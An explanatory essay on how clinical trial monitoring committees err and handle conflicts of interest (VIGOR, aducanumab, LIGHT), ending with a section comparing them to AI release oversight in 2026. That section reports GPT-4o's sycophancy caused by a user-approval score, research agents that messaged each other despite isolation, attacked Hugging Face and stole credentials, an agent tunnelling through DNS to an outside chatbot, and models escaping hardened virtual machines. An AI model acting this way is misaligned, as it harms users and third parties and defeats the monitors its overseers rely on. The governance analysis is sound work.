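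The investigators had also failed to report 31 of the 33 deaths promptly to the committee. The two they did report were of patients on probiotics whose bowels had lost their blood supply. The committee learned which treatment these two patients had received, searched the medical literature, found no known link to probiotics and advised continuing the trial. The same rare complication later turned out to have caused many of the other deaths on probiotics. If the investigators had reported every death promptly, the committee could have seen the pattern during the trial.

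The authorities could not establish that the failings had caused the high death rate. Stopping at the interim analysis would have prevented only about five deaths, judging by the death rates in the final results, because at most 112 patients had yet to enter the trial and about half of them would receive probiotics. The number would be lower if some of these patients had already enrolled when the committee met. Gill similarly thought a better design might have saved a few lives at best, but would have done much less damage to public trust in research.

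A boundary for harm like MERIT-HF's would not have stopped PROPATRIA at the interim analysis, when the z-statistic for deaths was about 1.6. Even at the end of the trial it was only 2.6, roughly where MERIT-HF's boundary began. The futility rule could have stopped the trial earlier because it did not require proof of harm, and the committee would have applied it correctly if somebody had noticed which group had more infections. Gill calculated that a trial designed to stop quickly if probiotics doubled the death rate would have ended after about 100 patients.

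### Futility declared, then disputed: aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Biogen and Eisai tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 participants in total. Each trial compared a low and a high dose with placebo for 18 months. The endpoint was the change in score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

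In March 2019 the companies stopped both trials for futility. The rule allowed this if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The interim analysis covered the 1,748 participants who had been enrolled long enough to complete the 18 months. The statisticians calculated conditional power by combining the two trials' results and assuming that the remaining participants in each would show the combined effect.

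An invented example shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose two trials are halfway through, with z at 1.5 in one and −0.7 in the other. The first trial's conditional power is 59% if its own trend continues, but 19%, just below the limit, if its remaining participants show the average effect of the two trials. Combining trials is sensible if the drug works equally well in both, because chance affects the average less than it affects either result alone. If something important differs between them, the weaker trial can make the stronger one look less promising than it is.

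Participants had continued to complete the trials between the cut-off for the interim analysis and the announcement. When the companies analysed the larger set of data, the two trials disagreed:

| Trial | Low dose, compared with placebo | High dose, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 15% less decline (p = 0.09) | 22% less decline (p = 0.01) |
| ENGAGE | 12% less decline (p = 0.23) | 2% more decline (p = 0.83) |

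In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all. It argued that the futility analysis had been wrong because the two trials differed. A 2017 change to the plan had let carriers of a gene linked to Alzheimer's receive the full high dose. ENGAGE had enrolled its participants slightly earlier than EMERGE, so fewer of them had received that dose for long. On this view, EMERGE was on course to succeed, and the companies ended it because of ENGAGE's results.

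Critics replied that Biogen had found this explanation only after seeing the data. David Knopman, David Jones and Michael Greicius argued in 2021 that two trials with opposite results could not prove that the drug worked. They added that a company gets an extra chance of a false positive if it may set aside a futility finding when later numbers look better. The benefit in EMERGE was also small, at 0.39 points on the 18-point scale, and about a third of participants on the high dose developed swelling in the brain. When FDA asked its outside advisers in November 2020 whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients.

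Stanev's distinction between the rule and the decision helps locate the mistake. The companies followed their rule, and stopping was reasonable given the numbers they had. Their mistake was adopting a rule that depended on the trials agreeing but didn't check whether they did. A separate calculation for each trial would have shown the conflict, and since futility rules are normally non-binding, the committee could have recommended waiting for more data.

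No one knows yet whether patients lost an effective drug. In later trials, similar antibodies modestly slowed decline, which makes EMERGE's result more believable but does not explain ENGAGE's. Biogen began another trial to settle the question, but in 2024 it dropped the drug and ended the trial.

### Guarding against these errors

Some of these errors happened by chance, and others happened because people misread the data or never received it, so no single safeguard would prevent them all. Conflicts of interest can also delay action on harm, as critics alleged happened in VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib.

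| Error | Cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping for benefit on an exaggerated effect | Few events and a lucky early lead | A minimum number of events, such as 250, as well as a strict early boundary |
| Continuing after a real difference has appeared | Hope that the difference will even out | An extra look within weeks, and a written reason for continuing |
| Misreading an interim result, as in PROPATRIA | Members who did not know the groups, and software that tested the wrong direction | An unblinded statistician, and a rehearsal on invented data with a known answer |
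| Missing a pattern of harm, as in PROPATRIA | Deaths that reached the committee late or not at all | Prompt reporting of every death, with its cause and the patient's treatment |
| Stopping for futility on a doubtful assumption, as with aducanumab | A forecast that combined two conflicting trials | Separate forecasts for each trial, under several assumptions |

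## Independence and conflicts of interest

A committee with sound data and a sensible boundary can still decide wrongly if its members have a reason to prefer one answer. People have a conflict of interest when they must judge on behalf of others, here the trial's participants, and could themselves gain or lose from the decision. A conflict gives outsiders a reason for doubt that they can rarely resolve, though it does not show that anyone judged badly.

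### What the usual rules cover

| Conflict | Example | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Owning the sponsor's shares or consulting for it | FDA advises against any continuing tie |
| Intellectual commitment | Having argued publicly that the drug works | FDA warns against members known for strong views on the treatment |
| Career dependence on the funder | Needing the next research grant from the agency that runs the trial | Largely uncovered |
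| Access to secret results | Trading on them, or passing them to someone who will | Confidentiality agreements and securities law |

FDA's advice is strictest about money. In 2006 it said that members should "generally" have no ongoing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor. The 2024 draft drops that qualification and also rules out ties to the sponsor's direct competitors, as Hogan Lovells pointed out. Someone with shares in a rival company could profit if the trial failed. But the advice covers only ongoing relationships, so a company can reward a member after the committee's work is over. It also doesn't cover a scientist's dependence on a public agency's grants, because the agency isn't a commercial sponsor.

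Rules against misusing secret results are clear but hard to enforce. The neurologist Sidney Gilman chaired the safety committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and also earned fees for advising investors. In 2008 he told Mathew Martoma, a trader at the hedge fund SAC Capital, about disappointing results before they became public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the fund's illegal profits and avoided losses at about $276 million, and a jury convicted Martoma in 2014.

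### The VIGOR trial

The drug company Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to show that its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding than naproxen, an older drug. Fewer patients on rofecoxib had confirmed ulcers, bleeding or similar problems (56, against 121 on naproxen), but more had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious event caused by a blood clot (45, against 19).

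In 2006 the US broadcaster NPR reported what the trial's five-member monitoring committee had known, drawing partly on internal Merck documents. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006) quotes much of the report. NPR's account of the committee's work runs as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Merck appoints the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt as chair. Weinblatt and his wife own $73,000 of Merck stock. |
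| November 1999 | The committee learns that 79 patients on rofecoxib and 49 on naproxen have had serious heart problems or died. It votes to continue and meet again in a month. |
| December 1999 | The risk is now twice as high on rofecoxib. At its last meeting, the committee lets the trial continue but asks Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. |
| Early 2000 | Merck wants to wait. Weinblatt insists, then accepts Merck's plan to count only heart problems reported by a date one month before the trial ends. |
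| Soon afterwards | Weinblatt signs a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Some patients are still taking the trial drugs. |

The November counts give a z of about 2.6, where MERIT-HF's boundary for harm began. Three experts NPR consulted, Eric Topol, Paul Armstrong and Curt Furberg, thought in retrospect that the committee should have ended the trial early.

The committee replied that it could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does, and VIGOR had no placebo group to separate the two explanations. Furberg answered that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. The committee's uncertainty was real, but it mattered more to science than to the participants, because under either explanation patients on rofecoxib had a higher risk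 of a heart attack than they would have had on naproxen. The committee could reasonably have weighed that risk against the smaller number of bleeding ulcers on rofecoxib, but its reply to NPR relied on the uncertainty about the cause.

The journal article on the trial left out three of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib because they came after the cut-off date, although gut problems were counted until the end of the trial. Thomas Schnitzer, a co-author of the article, told Pharm Exec that the committee had chosen the date. NPR reported that Merck proposed it and the chair agreed. Nobody could have known in advance exactly which events the date would exclude, but most were likely to be in the rofecoxib group because the risk there was twice as high. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial against placebo found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib.

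### What the money can and cannot prove

Weinblatt told NPR that he had used independent medical judgment throughout, and that the committee had completed its task when he joined the advisory board. The dates partly support him, because the contract came after the committee's last meeting. It could have affected the decision to continue only if he had expected it, and NPR reported no evidence that he had. But the contract came much sooner after the agreement about the cut-off date than after the decision to continue. Furberg said the contract could look like "a payback" for loyalty.

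The shares are harder to dismiss because the couple owned them when Weinblatt became chair. When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, its share price fell by about 27% in a day. A fall of that size would have cost the couple about $20,000, or four days' pay under the later contract. Bad news from VIGOR might have moved the price less.

Other evidence suggests that Weinblatt was not simply loyal to Merck. He pressed the company for an analysis that it wanted to postpone. Committees with no known financial ties have also let trials continue despite a worrying trend, as in CAST and VEST, so we can't infer the motive from the decision to continue VIGOR. Nobody can prove or disprove that the chair's finances influenced him, but Ellenberg thinks they surely led many people to suspect, fairly or not, that he had judged the safety data too leniently, perhaps without realising it.

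The way Merck set up the committee is easier to criticise. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer said this did not stifle discussion, but any member who wanted to call the drug dangerous had to do so in front of an employee of the company that made it.

Disclosure also failed. Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee. After NPR found Merck documents showing he had worked for the company then, Bjorkman checked his records and said he had forgotten some talks he gave for Merck in the summer of 1999. A rule requiring the sponsor to check each member's declaration against its own payment records would have caught the omission.

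Merck's board later commissioned a review of the company's conduct over Vioxx. The review found no evidence that senior managers had knowingly and improperly put people at risk. A securities lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* said such a finding from the company's own counsel could not surprise anyone. The reviewers may have been right, but Merck had paid them, so their report could not settle the matter for people who already distrusted the company.

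### A public funder in the room

NHLBI had designed and paid for the Women's Health Initiative, and its staff cared how the trials turned out, even though the institute had no drug to sell.

*Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), an account by members of the trials' monitoring committee, describes how the committee spent several years deciding what to do about early signs that hormones were harming the heart. Drawing on that account, Ellenberg reports that the institute's representatives saw the interim results, took full part in the meetings and would not let the members discuss their recommendations alone. The institute sometimes pressed the committee over its recommendations, and this seems to have been more than a lapse in one programme. A 2009 paper on the institute's procedures explained that when the institute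 was unhappy with a committee's recommendations, it worked with the committee on revised ones that the institute would accept.

Members of such committees are often scientists who rely on NIH grants. Ellenberg suspects that they may be reluctant to persist with advice that NIH staff dislike. A company can offer a member a consulting contract, but a public agency may be one of a researcher's few sources of money for a large study.

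Having the sponsor in the room has advantages. Institute staff knew the trials well, and the director could immediately accept the advice to stop the first hormone trial. But the committee could have invited the director in after reaching its decision. If a sponsor can negotiate over the advice, the public cannot tell which parts came from the independent experts.

In October 2011 the institute issued a revised policy that allows committees to meet without any institute staff. Ellenberg reads it as also restricting which staff may attend when a committee reviews confidential results. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases went further and barred staff with any scientific involvement in a study from monitoring its interim results.

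### How a leak ended the LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested whether a weight-loss drug combining naltrexone and bupropion raises the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes how the trial of 8,910 people ended early.

Before approving the drug, FDA required an interim analysis, after about a quarter of the expected events, to rule out a doubling of risk. The completed trial then had to rule out an increase of more than 40%. The sponsor, Orexigen, therefore needed to see interim results while the trial was still running. Orexigen, the monitoring committee and the academic steering committee agreed that only a small team at the company would see them, for use in the application to FDA.

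The committee released the results to Orexigen in November 2013. FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but complained publicly that far more people knew the results than the application required. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that, according to FDA, Orexigen had shared the results widely within the company and with business partners. FDA ruled that the trial could no longer serve as the second test but encouraged Orexigen to continue it.

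In March 2015 Orexigen made the results public in a patent and a securities filing. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, based on a hazard ratio of 0.59, or a 41% lower rate of events. The same month, the monitoring committee's next analysis showed that most of the benefit had disappeared.

| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio |
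|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| 64%, when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

Subtracting the first row from the last leaves 65 later events in the placebo group and 84 in the drug group, so the drug group did slightly worse after the first analysis, though chance could explain the difference. The early result was also suspect because a drug is unlikely to prevent deaths mainly in people who no longer take it. According to MDedge, the result came almost entirely from patients who had already stopped taking their pills, among whom 12 died in the placebo group and one in the drug group.

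The steering committee decided that the leak had ruined the trial's scientific integrity, and in May it recommended stopping. It also published the 50% results because it feared that doctors would prescribe the drug to protect patients' hearts. The trial could no longer provide FDA's second test. Nissen and colleagues concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain and that settling it would take a new trial.

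The leak may have destroyed less information than this suggests. Two years into the trial, only 27% of the drug group and 17% of the placebo group were still taking their pills, partly because participants had to stop if they lost too little weight. With so few people still on treatment, even a completed trial might have missed a real harm. But the leak left the public with a misleading claim of benefit, which the monitoring committee could not correct on its own because it had promised confidentiality.

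### The reporting statistician

In most industry trials, the reporting statistician is not the statistician who helps run the trial. This separation keeps interim results from influencing design decisions, and it also keeps the committee's questions confidential. If members worry about the liver and their statistician has to ask the sponsor for more liver data, the sponsor can infer their worry from the request.

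In 2017, an expert panel that included DeMets, Ellenberg and the biostatistician Thomas Fleming said that the separate statistician should know the trial's plan and how the hospitals collect the data, and should have all of the data from the start, not only what the planned tables require. The budget should also cover unplanned analyses. Without these, the committee may get a report from someone who can't explain it. Reports range from a dozen well-chosen tables to thousands of pages.

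Critics of the separation would keep the trial's own statistician as the committee's analyst, because that person knows the data best. If the sponsor then considered changing the design, it would bring in a second statistician who had not seen the results. Ellenberg thinks this could appeal to many, and it saves money, since most trials never need the second person. But the trial's statistician talks to the investigators every week, and they might ask whether a change is worth considering. A hesitant answer could reveal the trend in the results before anyone thought to call in the second statistician.

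Separation from the sponsor does not remove every conflict of interest. In many government-funded trials, one organisation employs the reporting statistician and also manages the data and the hospitals. If the statistician's report leads the committee to stop the trial, the organisation loses that work. The panel advised committees to be aware of this conflict. A contract that paid the organisation the same amount regardless of when the trial ended would reduce the conflict more than awareness would.

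### Appointment, pay and liability

Since the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members of a monitoring committee, anyone who wants to serve on more committees has some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult, even if they have no shares or consulting contract. Some critics have proposed that an independent public body appoint all members. Ellenberg considers this excessive and doubts that a single organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial.

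She suggests two lighter checks. FDA could review a sponsor's proposed committee members, as it already reviews candidates for its own advisory committees, and reject anyone with an apparent conflict. Or, if a trial had one central ethics board instead of a board at each hospital, that board could examine the committee members' finances. Both would leave the search for experts to the sponsor, which knows the field, and give someone else the power to refuse. FDA would need more staff, but a quick review would have given it enough reason to question the choice of a Merck shareholder to chair VIGOR's committee.

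The expert panel preferred to change who deals with the members. In an industry trial, the academics on the steering committee could recruit them, and the data coordinating centre could pay them. This would reduce the sponsor's direct contact with the members, though everyone would know that the money still came from the sponsor. The panel also objected that many companies give members the same contract as consultants who help develop products. Such contracts cover intellectual property at length but the member's duty to patients only briefly.

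Members also need protection from lawsuits. Injured participants might argue that the committee should have stopped a trial sooner, and investors might sue over their losses. Few committees have faced litigation, but in the decade before the panel's paper, several members had to defend lawsuits or give evidence. The panel considered some of the companies' contract terms unacceptable. Some contracts required members to cover the sponsor's legal costs, and others withdrew protection if a member was negligent, without specifying who would decide.

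Some panellists worried that full legal protection would make members careless. Others replied that car insurance covers negligent drivers without making them noticeably more reckless. Most of the panel favoured strong protection, and its paper recommended covering members unless a court found gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. It also recommended letting members choose their own lawyers. US law bars NIH from promising outside experts this cover directly, so several of its institutes arrange it through contractors.

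Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees, so that their protection would not depend on the sponsor. But insurers need to know how often claims succeed, and the cases she had heard of ended in confidential settlements.

### When the experts are connected

DeMets warned in 2013 of a serious shortage of experts with training and experience in monitoring trials. The 2017 panel cited a survey in which only 8% of committee members had received training for the role. The panel proposed courses and a kind of apprenticeship, in which a newcomer who knows the disease serves beside an experienced member. Stricter rules on conflicts make the shortage worse, at least for a while. In a rare disease, most of the specialists may have worked with the sponsor or one of its competitors, and FDA's draft would exclude anyone who still has such a tie.

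The panel itself illustrates the problem. Eight drug and device companies, including Merck, supported its meeting through registration fees, and its 18 authors included employees of Merck and AstraZeneca. One of the academic authors listed consulting work for 18 companies. The panel's members were also among the people who knew most about how committees work, so a panel without such ties would probably have known less.

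These ties differ, however, in how much relevant knowledge members gain from them. Owning shares in a company doesn't help anyone recognise a dangerous side effect, so banning members' shareholdings doesn't reduce the committee's expertise. Consulting for the sponsor may give a member knowledge of the drug, but the sponsor can supply that knowledge in the open session. But someone who has run trials of similar drugs may be the only person who recognises a rare complication. Excluding everyone who has done such research could make a committee more independent and worse at protecting patients.

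Strong opinions are the hardest conflicts to regulate, because people who have studied a treatment for years usually have a view of it. A committee could include two specialists who disagree, along with a statistician from another field who has no stake in the argument. If the only available specialist has a disqualifying tie, the members can ask that person in the open session what to look for, then examine the results by arm without the specialist.

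## Who can stop an AI release in late 2026

Merck chose and paid the committee that monitored the VIGOR trial, but the FDA could still refuse the drug. An AI developer normally decides whether to release its own model. The other bodies involved differ in what they see, who pays them and whether they can do more than advise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, finished about a day later, and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

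The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that a scoring system rates highly. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

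Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Trial in which a small share of users got the new version | Users liked it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

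The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on users' approval, so a flattering model would do well even if its advice was bad. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from people looking for faults. OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them, written a test for it and run that test before deciding. The delay would have done little harm, since users already had a working model.

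OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even if the numbers looked good. In its account, OpenAI did not mention any role for a board committee or an outside reviewer.

### Reviewers inside the developers

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would become independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

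The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, has tracked these concessions. The committee now belongs to the foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

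Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. The public usually learns less than this about a DMC's dealings with its sponsor, but it still does not know why the committee wanted the delays.

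The committee has more power than a DMC, which can only recommend, but it is less independent. In September 2026, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so a refusal that hurt the company would also make the foundation poorer. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so it is unclear exactly which decisions the committee can veto.

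The Safety Advisory Group sits below the committee and is made up of OpenAI's own leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, the group recommends safeguards, which senior leadership can approve or reject. The group has an advisory role like a DMC's, but it is less independent of OpenAI than a DMC is of a trial's sponsor.

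OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes when these reviews take place. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains the three stages. A model begins in research, where OpenAI keeps it in an isolated environment. It then moves to internal deployment, where staff use it for real work and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. The last stage is public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and the board committee oversees the process. Outside parties also test the most capable models before release.

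These reviews depend on the people who do the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

The legal force of OpenAI's promises also varies. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that framework. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework omits some of the strongest commitments in the Preparedness Framework, such as stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. It also largely leaves out models that only OpenAI's staff use.

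Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governs its release decisions. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. The trust could therefore change who ran the company, but it did not vote on releases. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy, dropping a promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell short and relying more on published risk reports.

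Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level". The company can release the model only if an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. That body can refuse, but it answers to the company that wants to release the model.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months, after a failure during an internal cybersecurity test. Not For Private Gain's chronology begins in May, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) started leaving one another messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal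 server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

About 700 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

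A final release check would probably not have prevented the attack. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal.

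On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest cyber capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed jobs one by one before letting them resume, and that many stayed paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) discusses the pause alongside cyber incidents that every major AI company had recently reported.

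OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step.

The second pause began on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

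During this pause OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety, according to Ray's 28 September report, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The decision applied only to that version. By mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models available.

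These events are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay, but weaker evidence that it will do so in time. Both pauses followed a failure, and OpenAI decided when each should end. The second failure came about three weeks after the largest run restarted, which suggests that the first round of repairs was incomplete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company later had its strongest models attack its defences, the models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, the sealed-off software computers meant to contain them.

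Such a pause would be more than time for repairs if it came with a rule for restarting. OpenAI has moved some way towards one. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

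### Evaluators with desks at OpenAI

Anthropic had pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do likewise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations for a pilot. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
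| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models to find problems in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

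Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms most fully. Transluce's staff will see selected models, the models' written reasoning, records of earlier tests and safety-case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one of the financial ties that cast doubt on the VIGOR committee. But OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

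Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If these restrictions affect its conclusions, it can say so publicly. The Safety and Security Committee will have a source of evidence that does not pass through OpenAI's leaders, because it will receive the complete report and Transluce can bring concerns directly to it.

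Apollo's terms let it publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement.

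That right has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models would act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did. A DMC in the same position would normally complain to the sponsor in private.

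Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but argued that it broke Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a release. An evaluator's influence depends on whether its report arrives before the decision and whether the board committee acts on it.

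### Auditors and a standards body

More outside scrutiny is due under an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September. In early December the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

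Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments do not allow an auditor to delay a release. Each company will choose its own auditor, as most drug companies choose their own DMCs. An auditor who finds serious faults may worry about losing the contract, so it matters who can dismiss the auditor, the board committee or the managers.

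Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could stop a company from choosing an easy test for its own model. But the body would judge its founders' models, and it has no announced power to refuse a release.

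### What governments can do

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. California can fine a company that breaks its own published framework, but SB 53 does not require companies to get the state's permission before a release.

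The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, if necessary with access to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

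Unlike a drug regulator, the Commission doesn't approve models before their release, so it will often act when people are already using them. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. This makes an internal failure like the Hugging Face attack harder for the Commission to act on than a dangerous product on sale.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the order in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It also reported that OpenAI had at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

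Officially, the federal system is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. In August, Axios noted that the details of the review were still not public. But a company that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to decline a review.

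The June order shows that a government can stop a model within days, but it is a poor guide to how a release check should decide. When the FDA suspends a drug trial, it must give the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days, and its regulations list the permitted grounds. The federal review of AI models has no comparable public standard for developers. The government also has interests of its own because it buys AI from the companies it reviews, including OpenAI, which has a contract with the Pentagon.

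Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to give the government clearer power to block risky training. He proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), but it is not yet law.

### Who holds a veto

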